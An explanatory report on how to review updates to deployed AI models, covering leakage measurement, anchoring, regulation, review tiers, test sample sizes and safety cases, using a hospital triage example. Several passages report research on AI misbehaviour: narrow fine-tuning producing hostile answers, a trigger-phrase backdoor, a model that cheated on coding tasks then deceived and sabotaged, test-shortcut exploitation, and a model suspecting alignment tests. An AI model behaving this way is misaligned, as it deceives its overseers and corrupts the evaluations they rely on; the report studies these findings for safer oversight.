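A deployment's consequence class stays the same from one update to the next. If a developer set the level of review from that class alone, correcting a typo in the triage assistant's greeting would get as much scrutiny as retraining the model behind it. An update built for the writing aid would get the writing aid's light review, even if it also changed urgency ratings at the hospital. So a reviewer has to rate the reach of the change as well as the deployment.

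A change's stated purpose is as poor a guide to its reach as its size is, at least when the change involves training. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained language models on narrow tasks, such as answering medical questions, and then measured how often the models' other decisions changed.

### Measuring changes outside the declared scope

In their method, the developer writes down the declared scope before training. This is the set of inputs on which the update should change behavior. The developer also publishes a hash of the scope, a short code computed from its text that would no longer match if someone edited the scope later. This prevents a developer from training first and then defining the scope to fit whatever changed. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same inputs and counts the decisions that differ. The comparison doesn't require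 knowing the right answers, so the inputs can be ordinary user traffic.

The update's footprint is the set of inputs on which the two models decide differently. Three quantities describe it:

- φ is the size of the footprint, as a share of all traffic.
- λ is leakage, the share of decisions outside the declared scope that change.
- κ is containment, the share of changed decisions that fall inside the declared scope.

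If m is the share of traffic inside the scope, and λ_in is the share of in-scope decisions that change, then:

φ = m × λ_in + (1 − m) × λ

κ = m × λ_in / φ

For example, one medical update had a declared scope covering 18.4 percent of traffic. It changed 22.1 percent of decisions inside that scope and 9.9 percent outside it. Out of 10,000 questions, it would change about 407 decisions on medical questions and 808 on other questions. Containment, the share of changed decisions that fell inside the declared scope, was 407 out of 1,215, or 33.5 percent.

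A limit on total changes would not work, because a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. One update's in-scope changes alone affected 2.1 percent of all traffic, so a 2 percent limit would have rejected it even with no leakage.

Most tests used two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Further runs used a Mistral model and other Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The traffic was a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. A model's decision was the answer letter it gave the highest probability.

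Usama and Qadir trained a medical update, a legal update and a policy update, each on 2,000 examples. The policy update imitated a company rule to file science and technology news under business. The table gives results for LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model and update | In-scope decisions changed | Leakage | Containment | Net accuracy change outside scope | Out-of-scope decisions that switched between right and wrong |
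|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points | 7.7% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points | 7.4% |
| Qwen, policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points | 18.0% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 points | 12.6% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 points | 11.8% |
| Llama, policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 points | 23.7% |

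Across all the models and repeated runs, only about 7 to 36 percent of the decisions changed by these kinds of updates fell within the declared scope. Noise explains little of this, because rerunning an unchanged model with the requests grouped differently, which alters the rounding in its calculations, changed less than 1 percent of decisions.

The amount of training data did not predict leakage. All six updates in the table used the same number of examples, yet their leakage ranged from 9.5 to 30.5 percent. Another update used only 400 examples and leaked far more. It taught the models false facts, so every target was an answer the old model treated as wrong, and the models learned to avoid their old answers everywhere. Qwen changed 98 percent of its out-of-scope decisions, and its accuracy fell to 7.6 percent, below the 28.6 percent expected from guessing.

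Usama and Qadir asked a language model whether each question fell within the update's stated scope, and also measured how closely each question resembled the training data. Both methods did about as well as chance at predicting which out-of-scope decisions would change. One reason, in the case of the policy update, is that the models had partly learned to favor the letter C. Business was always option C in the news questions, and more than 80 percent of the out-of-scope changes were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 percent without weakening the intended change.

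A short trial run was much more informative. The researchers trained a pilot version for a quarter of the usual steps and used its changes to forecast those of the real update. The forecasts were good for seven of eight combinations of update and model. For the medical and legal updates, the old model's near-ties changed 50 to 60 percent of the time, compared with less than half a percent for its most confident decisions. For a triage assistant, this suggests looking most closely at patients on the border between two urgency ratings.

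### How accuracy scores hide leakage

Developers usually check for side effects by running a standard set of tests and comparing scores. The Qwen medical update would have passed this check easily on questions outside its scope, because accuracy rose by 1.1 points. But accuracy scores show only the net change in right answers. Out of 10,000 such questions, about 440 answers went from wrong to right, 330 from right to wrong, and 220 from one wrong answer to another.

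Those 330 new errors matter if they fall in high-stakes cases. A hospital would not accept worse heart-attack advice in exchange for better advice about rashes, even if the average improved. Ten fine-tuned models published by other people showed the same pattern, changing 6 to 14 percent of decisions while their net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points.

Leakage has the opposite limitation, so a reviewer needs both measures. Leakage counts good and bad changes alike, so a high figure may include real improvements. It also doesn't show whether the intended change was wise, even when the figure is low.

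### Reducing leakage by anchoring to the old model

Leakage closely followed how far an update moved the model's answer probabilities on out-of-scope inputs, a distance usually measured by KL divergence. Across 256 trained variants, the rank correlation between leakage and this distance was 0.94, where 1 would mean they always rose together.

This suggests penalizing the distance directly during training. Usama and Qadir call the technique anchoring, and its training objective is:

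total loss = task loss + β × average KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on anchor prompts

The anchor prompts need no correct answers because the new model only has to match the old one on them. β sets how strongly training enforces that match. With β at 1, leakage from the policy update fell from 21.8 to 1.6 percent on Qwen and from 30.5 to 2.7 percent on Llama. Leakage from the medical updates fell from 9.9 to 3.3 percent on Qwen and from 15.9 to 5.2 percent on Llama. Common alternatives, such as training less or mixing in old examples, either left much more leakage or removed much of the intended policy change.

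Anchoring also made it practical to certify updates, which means showing statistically that leakage is below a chosen limit. For the medical, legal and policy updates on both models, the best anchored versions met a 5 percent limit after 200 to 1,750 out-of-scope samples, while none of the ordinary LoRA updates met it. The test has to account for repeated checks as results arrive. In simulations with a 2 percent limit, rerunning an ordinary test every five samples wrongly passed a third of the updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, though the intended error rate was 5 percent.

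On Qwen, anchoring reduced the medical updates' gains on medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. The anchor prompts also had to share the format of the real traffic, and the Mistral model never reliably met the 5 percent limit.

A low average can also hide severe damage to a small group of inputs. One anchored version of the false-facts update leaked only 5.3 percent overall on Qwen but changed about 90 percent of answers to questions closely related to the edited facts. Usama and Qadir therefore recommend declaring and certifying important groups separately.

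Small changes outside an update's declared scope can also add up. After four successive ordinary updates, Llama's decisions differed from the original model's on 41.1 percent of traffic outside all the declared scopes, compared with 5.8 percent with anchoring. But the guarantees weaken with each update, and after about 20 updates certified at 5 percent each, they guarantee nothing. A company that updates its model every two weeks would reach that point in under a year.

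*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes, before any update, a region of weights within which the model keeps its performance on an earlier task. The method then moves any proposed update back inside that region, whatever data produced it. The researchers tested it on small image benchmarks, hate-speech classification and adaptation to new languages. The guarantee covers only properties that someone specified in advance, and those are difficult to specify for a model with thousands of uses.

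### Open-ended answers

Long written answers are much harder to certify than choices between options. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 opening messages from real chats and had another language model judge whether each answer kept substantially the same content. Rerunning the unchanged models with requests grouped differently changed the substance of 21.4 percent of Qwen's answers and 11.4 percent of Llama's, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long answer can change the rest of it.

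Ordinary updates changed 40 to 51 percent of answers. Anchoring brought the Qwen updates close to the noise level, but the noise alone exceeds 10 percent, so no version could meet a limit of 5 or even 10 percent. The judging model was not checked against human judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Multiple-choice results can't replace a test of free text. When Usama and Qadir trained the smallest Qwen model to solve math problems, the spillover on multiple-choice questions was only 3.4 percent. But the substance of the model's short answers to unrelated factual questions changed 36.3 percent of the time, against a noise level of 5.9 percent.

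This is awkward for an update that makes a model more direct, because much of its intended effect is on free text. But the highest-stakes outputs in the running example are decisions about refunds and urgency, which a developer can compare before and after the update even though it can't certify every sentence around them.

The experiments also leave out much of what large AI companies do. The updates were small and each had a single purpose, and the questions came from benchmarks. A company's main round of post-training, which has many goals at once, could affect untargeted behavior more or less than these updates did.

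### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

Some narrow updates change a model's general conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, including statements that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

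In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so a reviewer who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Misaligned answers reached 40 percent in some models, and the effect appeared even in one with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at Anthropic then found it in more realistic training, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive and sabotage in other settings. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. An OpenAI team found that training on a few hundred good examples could undo the effect,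 but someone has to notice the problem first.

Most of this work started with deliberately bad training data or a model that had learned to cheat, so it gives less reason to expect that a well-made update would make a model hostile just because it gives fewer caveats. Usama and Qadir's medical updates, which used ordinary exam questions, changed only 1.4 to 2.1 percent of the models' decisions about refusing unsafe requests, slightly above the noise.

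An experiment on medical advice shows how an update could harm patients without making a model hostile. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on deliberately wrong medical advice. They then gave it 93 descriptions of urgent situations and counted how often it recommended immediate help. The rate fell from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. A second version, similarly fine-tuned on correct advice, showed no significant change, which suggests that the wrong advice caused the drop, rather than medical fine-tuning as such.

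On Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of training cut the rate of recommending urgent care from 46.2 to 2.2 percent. These small models were already poor triage assistants, and the study used a keyword search to identify urgent-care recommendations. The test itself is the useful part for a reviewer. Ciaperoni and colleagues chose one behavior that could save a life, collected cases where it mattered, and decided beforehand that a change of more than 10 points would count as a shift, whereas a general medical benchmark might have shown little change.

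They also found that changing a prompt can affect answers on topics the prompt doesn't mention. They gave another model ten examples of step-by-step answers to tasks such as debugging code and cleaning data, with no medical content. Its answers to 45 medical questions then contained about one extra cautionary phrase for every two answers. Three examples of confident medical answers shifted its answers toward overconfidence by a similar amount. Phrase counts are a crude measure, but these results are a reason to test changes to a shared system prompt on topics beyond the one it mentions.

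### When the law requires a fresh review

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification." According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), a change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The act's preamble is slightly broader and includes changes that "may affect" compliance.

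Ferrario uses the case of an emergency-department triage system to show how hard this is to apply. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and some stop trusting it. Ferrario argues that the new constraints and explanations make it a different system unless the provider had planned for them.

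The leakage findings expose a weakness in this rule. A provider can judge whether a change affects compliance only by looking for effects, and the medical and legal updates would have looked harmless if judged by average accuracy. The purpose test would not have helped either, since those updates did not change the models' purpose.

The act also exempts some changes to systems that keep learning after release. These changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. But a description of the intended change gives little information about what else will change. A provider relying on the exemption should also have to show that behavior outside the description stayed the same.

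Changes that rightly skip a new assessment can still matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that people learn when to rely on a system and retraining can make what they learned wrong without warning. They propose telling users only about changes that cross set thresholds, because announcing every change would overwhelm users. For the triage assistant, that would mean telling nurses that a missing caveat no longer means what it used to.

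#### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA has a more developed way to approve changes to medical devices in advance, called a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance from December 2024 on AI-enabled devices describes three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
- The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
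- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release a listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier version of the plan with only two parts, covering the expected changes and the method for making them.

Manufacturers have used such plans since at least 2020, when the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart. That authorization shows that a manufacturer can get changes approved in advance. Judging whether the plans keep later updates safe would require data on how those updates performed, including in cases the plans did not target.

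These plans come closer than the EU rule to the declared-scope method, because the manufacturer commits to the change and the tests before retraining. How well they catch unintended changes depends heavily on those tests. A protocol that allowed average accuracy on other tasks to fall by up to 1 point would have passed all four medical and legal updates in the table above. A manufacturer could fix this by adding a leakage limit and separate limits for groups such as urgent patients. The manufacturer would still have trouble with a device built on another company's model, because it can't list in advance the changes that company will make.

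#### California's frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

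The law does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. OpenAI, for example, has rules for when to reassess an updated model. A company could include a leakage limit in its definition, but nothing requires it to.

The risk assessments concern disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law is therefore poorly suited to triggering a review of harms like the one in the running example, where each of several hospitals misses a few more heart attacks.

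### Proposals for sorting updates

The nonprofit Future Society has proposed matching the depth of review to the type of update. Its researchers studied 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025, and sorted the updates into eight types. They report in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that 61.1 percent of the updates could increase systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Only 4.8 percent focused on improving safety and security.

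The 61.1 percent figure is a judgment about what could happen, and it does not mean most updates made models more dangerous. It counts updates that add features or make a model more widely available, such as launching a phone app.

The researchers would require a full risk assessment when an update expands capabilities, adds features or brings a model to a new platform. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools could get a simpler assessment or none, and the researchers say regulators should encourage safety updates. This would save a lot of work, but it relies on the developer's description of the update. "Improved medical answers" and "more direct responses" might both sound like minor performance improvements. Safety updates can also have side effects. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often could make it refuse a worried patient's question about an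 overdose.

Changelogs are also incomplete. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), named for undisclosed changes that materially affect users, scored nine AI providers on 29 questions about how well outsiders can track changes. The average score was 44.4 percent of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest and Meta lowest. Eight of the nine published a changelog, but fewer than half documented behavior changes to existing versions, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

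A provider can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model the company had tested.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host other developers' models. Only one disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model, which can affect the model's answers. Another, Replicate, identified every version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer could confirm that nothing had changed. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. A low score reflects poor disclosure rather than poor internal review.

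They propose three triggers for action after a change. Their example thresholds are only illustrative.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
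| Component | Any change to a system prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or similar part | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

The component trigger covers changes that rules about model weights would miss. The drift trigger comes closest to measuring leakage, although it would need a threshold above the noise that Usama and Qadir found in free text. But drift leads only to new documentation, even if the changed answers were urgency ratings. The capability trigger could miss such a change, since a model can give worse triage advice without gaining a capability or refusing more often. The authors acknowledge that a company could also tune its model to the fixed prompts while the model's behavior changed elsewhere.

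### Rating reach in three classes

Reviewers should base a rating on measured effects where possible and assume wide reach where measurements are missing. In the scheme below, a critical group is a set of inputs where a wrong decision could do serious harm, such as urgent patients. The 5 percent limit is illustrative. Most of Usama and Qadir's anchored updates could meet it, and a hospital may well want a stricter one.

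| Reach | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Contained | The system's design keeps the change inside its declared scope, or tests support leakage below 5% overall and in every critical group, including for important statements in free text |
| Partial | Tests support leakage below 5% for decisions in every critical group, but leakage is higher elsewhere or unknown for important free text |
| Broad | Leakage in a critical group could be 5% or more, or nobody has tested a change to something that several deployments share |

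The developer should declare the scope and the critical groups before making the change. It should also run the old version twice to measure the noise, and occasionally compare the newest version with one from many updates ago, since small unintended changes accumulate.

How the developer makes a change can matter more than its purpose. If the developer makes the writing aid more direct by adding a line to that product's own system prompt, the reach is contained, because the other products never receive the line. If the developer puts the same line in a system prompt all three products share, the reach counts as broad until tests show otherwise. For a filter or routing rule, the developer can replay recorded requests to see which ones the new version would handle differently.

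In the running example, the developer retrains the shared model, so the update is initially classified as broad. Suppose the declared scope is requests to draft or edit text. The developer runs both versions on 3,000 past refund claims and 3,000 past triage cases, including 150 urgent ones. (These numbers are illustrative.) The new model decides 120 refund claims and 90 triage cases differently, for a total leakage of 3.5 percent. That is under the limit, but 12 of the changed triage ratings are for urgent patients, or 8 percent of that group, so the update is still classified as broad.

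The developer then retrains the model, using past claims and triage cases as anchor prompts. Now only 3 of the 150 urgent ratings (2 percent) change, but with so few cases the true rate could still be slightly above 5 percent. The developer collects 1,500 urgent cases and finds 30 changes, the same rate, but the larger sample supports a true rate below 3 percent. If the other critical groups, such as customers with large refund claims, also pass, the reach falls to partial.

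The triage assistant's explanations for nurses, which used to contain the caveats, have not yet been tested. The developer can turn the most important caveats into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the explanation for a patient with jaw pain mentions a possible heart attack. The change's reach is reclassified as contained if those warnings are as common as before, but it returns to broad if they have disappeared from a fifth of the urgent cases, even though the urgency ratings have hardly changed.

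## Setting what each review tier requires

The illustrative matrix below combines consequence class and reach into four review tiers, with Tier 1 the lightest and Tier 4 the strictest.

| Consequence class | Contained reach | Partial reach | Broad reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Medium | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| High | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |

Reviewers who apply the matrix mechanically would let some dangerous changes through too easily. A change counts as contained if it stays inside its declared scope, but that scope may include the most dangerous decisions in the product. An update intended to change urgency ratings for chest pain would count as contained even if it changed every one of them. So if the declared scope includes the decisions that determined the deployment's class, the reviewer should treat the change's reach over those decisions as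 broad.

The 5 percent leakage limit is also too loose for a hospital. The retrained model changed 2 percent of urgent ratings. In a hospital with 1,000 urgent patients a week, that is 20 patients, and all 20 changes could be for the worse. A change in a high-class deployment should therefore drop to Tier 2 only if the system's design prevents it from affecting anything else. Correcting a typo in a greeting that the interface displays would qualify. If the case for containment depends on test results, the change should stay in Tier 3.

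The invented update gets these tiers as its reach rating changes:

| Deployment | First version (broad) | Version anchored to the old model, explanations untested (partial) | Same version, if the explanations keep their warnings (contained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Refund agent | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Triage assistant | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The writing aid stays in Tier 2 because the developer wants the update to change its text, and the worst that can go wrong is a missing qualification.

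### What each tier asks for

Each tier also requires the evidence that lower tiers require. A downstream deployer, such as the hospital in the triage example, is an organization that builds a product or service on another company's model.

| Tier | Evidence added | Reviewer | Who approves | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of the intended change and a replay of recent requests | A colleague or an automated check | The team making the change | A failed test, or no way to restore the old version |
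| 2 | Comparison of old and new decisions in every critical group, with a person grading a sample of the changed ones | Someone who did not make the change | The product's owner | An unexplained rise in harmful decisions |
| 3 | Enough expert-graded cases to detect the smallest rise that would matter, a test of the human check, and a written safety argument | People outside the team's reporting line, who choose some of the tests | A senior manager responsible for safety, and the downstream deployer | A missed limit, missing evidence or an unanswered objection |
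| 4 | A full safety case, and tests on cases the developer has never seen | An outside organization with access to the model and its records | A senior executive and the deployer's accountable professional, each with a veto | Anything that blocks Tier 3, or an assumption that nobody will monitor |

At Tiers 1 and 2, the person who approves a release can accept a gap in the evidence if they record it as a risk. At the higher tiers, a gap blocks the proposed release, and the developer has to fill the gap or request a narrower release.

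The downstream deployer gets a say starting at Tier 3 because it knows things the developer doesn't and will have to answer for any harm. A hospital, for example, knows how long its nurses spend with each patient and what they do when the assistant and the patient disagree.

The required independence of reviewers increases faster across these tiers than in DO-178C, where a different engineer on the same team can be enough. A teammate can catch a coding mistake in a system prompt, but may share the team's belief that fewer caveats are an improvement.

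### How many test cases the evidence takes

Showing that a failure is rare takes a very different number of cases than showing that it is no more common than before.

The triage assistant might, in rare cases, suggest a dangerous dose of painkiller to a waiting patient. As with aircraft software, if n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials to about 47,000, and allowing for two raises it to about 63,000.

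A model that meets the limit can easily fail this test by chance. One that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80 percent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 134,000 cases.

For a comparison between versions tested on separate sets of cases, the approximate number needed for each version is:

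n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ is the new one. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, in either direction, when the rate has not changed.

| What the developer wants to detect | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| A rise in failures from 1% to 1.5% | About 7,700 |
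| A rise in failures from 0.01% to 0.015% | About 785,000 |
| A rise in missed urgent patients from 3% to 5% | About 1,500 |
| A fall in the share of errors nurses catch, from 90% to 80% | About 200 planted errors |

The first two rows show the same relative rise, but the failures in the second row are 100 times rarer, so the test needs about 100 times as many cases. This makes it impractical to demand proof about every rare failure at every tier.

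The test in the last row requires the fewest resources and is arguably the most important for this update, because no test of the model alone can show whether nurses stop looking for heart attacks once the caveats disappear.

Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because only cases where one version succeeds and the other fails provide information about the difference. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, with only the new version failing on 0.6 percent of cases and only the old version failing on 0.1 percent. About 2,200 shared cases would be enough to detect this increase, instead of 7,700 for each version.

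A developer could still pass a badly designed comparison by testing too little. With 50 urgent cases, almost any rise in missed cases will look like chance. At Tiers 3 and 4, the developer should therefore have to show that any rise is below a stated limit. If both versions really miss 3 percent of urgent patients, showing that the new version is less than 1 percentage point worse takes about 3,600 separate cases per version, at 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of success.

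### When test cases differ from real traffic

All these figures hold only if the test cases resemble a random draw from real use. Suppose 5 percent of patients describe their symptoms through an interpreter and the tests include none of them. A clean run of 30,000 cases then provides no evidence about that group. If the assistant fails 1 percent of those patients, those failures alone amount to 1 in 2,000 across all patients, five times the limit the developer thought it had met.

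Cases can also be too alike. If a developer has a model rewrite 300 patient stories 100 times each, it gets 30,000 prompts, but rewrites of the same story tend to succeed or fail together, so they may provide little more evidence than 300 trials.

The software around a model, including its tools, memory and retries, can also change what a test measures, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains. In one set of cyberattack tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 percent. A developer who tests the triage model through a plain chat window may therefore learn little about how it behaves inside the hospital's records system.

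Test scores can overstate a model's abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Models may also recognize a test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. This weakens the assumption that test results carry over to real use, though it doesn't show that the model would act differently there. Replaying recent real cases through the real interface would reduce most of these problems, if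 the hospital can lawfully share the cases.

### The limit on demonstrating very rare failures

Two papers from 1993 explain why better statistics don't remove the limit for extremely rare failures. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the obvious ways to avoid enormous test times, including redundancy. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million. But nobody can assume independence, because different teams find the same problems hard, and testing for it takes about as long as measuring the joint failure rate directly. The same objection applies to using a second AI model to check the first, especially if the two learned from similar data.

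Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for a certain time without failure, should give only even odds that it will run that long again without failure. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is n/(n + m). After 30,000 clean trials, the chance that the assistant gets through a million patients without suggesting a dangerous dose is therefore about 3 percent.

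Any stronger claim relies on other grounds for confidence, such as the quality of the development process or the record of earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such grounds could justify a claim to meet the strictest aviation targets.

AI developers can run millions of tests in parallel, which engineers in 1993 could not, so machine time is rarely the obstacle. A Tier 4 review is more likely to run out of realistic cases and clinicians to grade them.

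### Evidence carried over from an old version

If every test had to start again after a change, as in the aviation calculation, a long record of safe use would be worthless the day after an update. A developer can keep part of its value by measuring how many decisions changed:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of decisions that changed

This holds because every decision the new version gets wrong either changed in the update or was already wrong. If the old model missed 3 percent of urgent patients and the update changed the ratings of 2 percent of urgent patients, the new model misses at most 5 percent.

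That bound is too weak to justify approving a release, but it narrows down which cases need review. Of the 1,500 urgent cases in the running example, only 30 got a different rating. Clinicians can grade those 30 and ignore the other 1,470, since neither version did better on them. If 20 of the changes were for the worse and 10 for the better, the miss rate in the sample rose by about 0.7 percentage points.

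The old version's record counts only if the patients, the interface and the human checks have stayed the same, and if someone would have noticed its failures. That last condition is hard to meet in triage, where many failures are never discovered. Evidence about how often nurses catch errors shouldn't carry over to this update at all, because the nurses will be reading different explanations.

Anthropic has tried a broader kind of carry-over. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk of sabotage from two of its models was very low, and that this assessment also covered future models within a specified scope. Stating the scope beforehand is good practice, but it only records what the developer expects to stay the same, and the models still have to be compared to find out whether it did.

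### Safety cases that survive updates

The written argument at the higher tiers is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. The context is part of the claim, so the triage assistant and the refund agent need separate cases even though they share a model.

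Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use a common format with three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A short version for the triage update might look like this:

- **Claim:** the update does not increase the number of urgent patients whom both the assistant and the nurse miss.
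- **Argument:** the number cannot rise if the assistant misses no more urgent patients than before and nurses catch at least the same share of those misses.
- **Evidence:** graded comparisons of urgent cases, and an exercise with planted errors.
- **Assumptions:** a nurse examines every patient, and the hospital runs the version that the developer tested.

Traditional safety cases can remain valid until the next design change because engineers know what the system should do and the same input gives the same output. Lee and colleagues explain that AI is different because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. Developers also often have no settled right answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than an existing one. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes, or even hear about it.

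One of their four reusable patterns is for systems that keep changing. It is part of a continuous process in which test and monitoring results update a versioned safety case, and live measurements stay linked to the claims they support. For the triage assistant, each claim would list the model version, system prompt and human check it depends on. If the developer replaced the model, the claim about missed patients would lack support until the developer repeated the comparison, but a claim about who can read patient records could remain supported.

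This would save a lot of repeated work, but automatic updates mainly refresh the evidence for an existing argument. If the old case treated the assistant's caveats as harmless wording, nobody would be measuring their effect on nurses, and a change to the assistant could remove them while every monitored figure stayed normal. A person still has to reread the argument and look for new ways the change could cause harm. "No worse than before" also has to mean no worse than a fixed early version, because small changes accumulate.

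In its September 2026 guidelines for its own use of safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is training that rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

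*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, describes several safeguards in the procedure. Another member of the team writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the people running the training must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect.

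Those rules concern training, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also puts reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. The dissent report would transfer well to Tier 3, where a colleague assigned to argue against the more direct model would probably ask what nurses used the caveats for. The pause plan is also useful because it sets out in advance which discovery would end permission to continue. But only people inside OpenAI hold vetoes, so a hospital would need its own veto.

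### How independent an outside review can be

Hiring an outside organization doesn't guarantee an independent review, because the developer may choose what the organization sees, pay for its work or decide what it can publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
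|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
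| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure confidence in the findings, and the recommendations for who should use them depend mainly on how advanced a company's AI is, so they can miss high-stakes uses of less advanced AI. For example, a hospital could run triage on an older, weaker model whose developer faces less scrutiny, though its patients would be no safer than with a newer model. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking governments to set especially strong audit requirements when they buy AI for fields such as health and defense. A Tier 4 review could reasonably require AAL-2, though few organizations can provide it yet.

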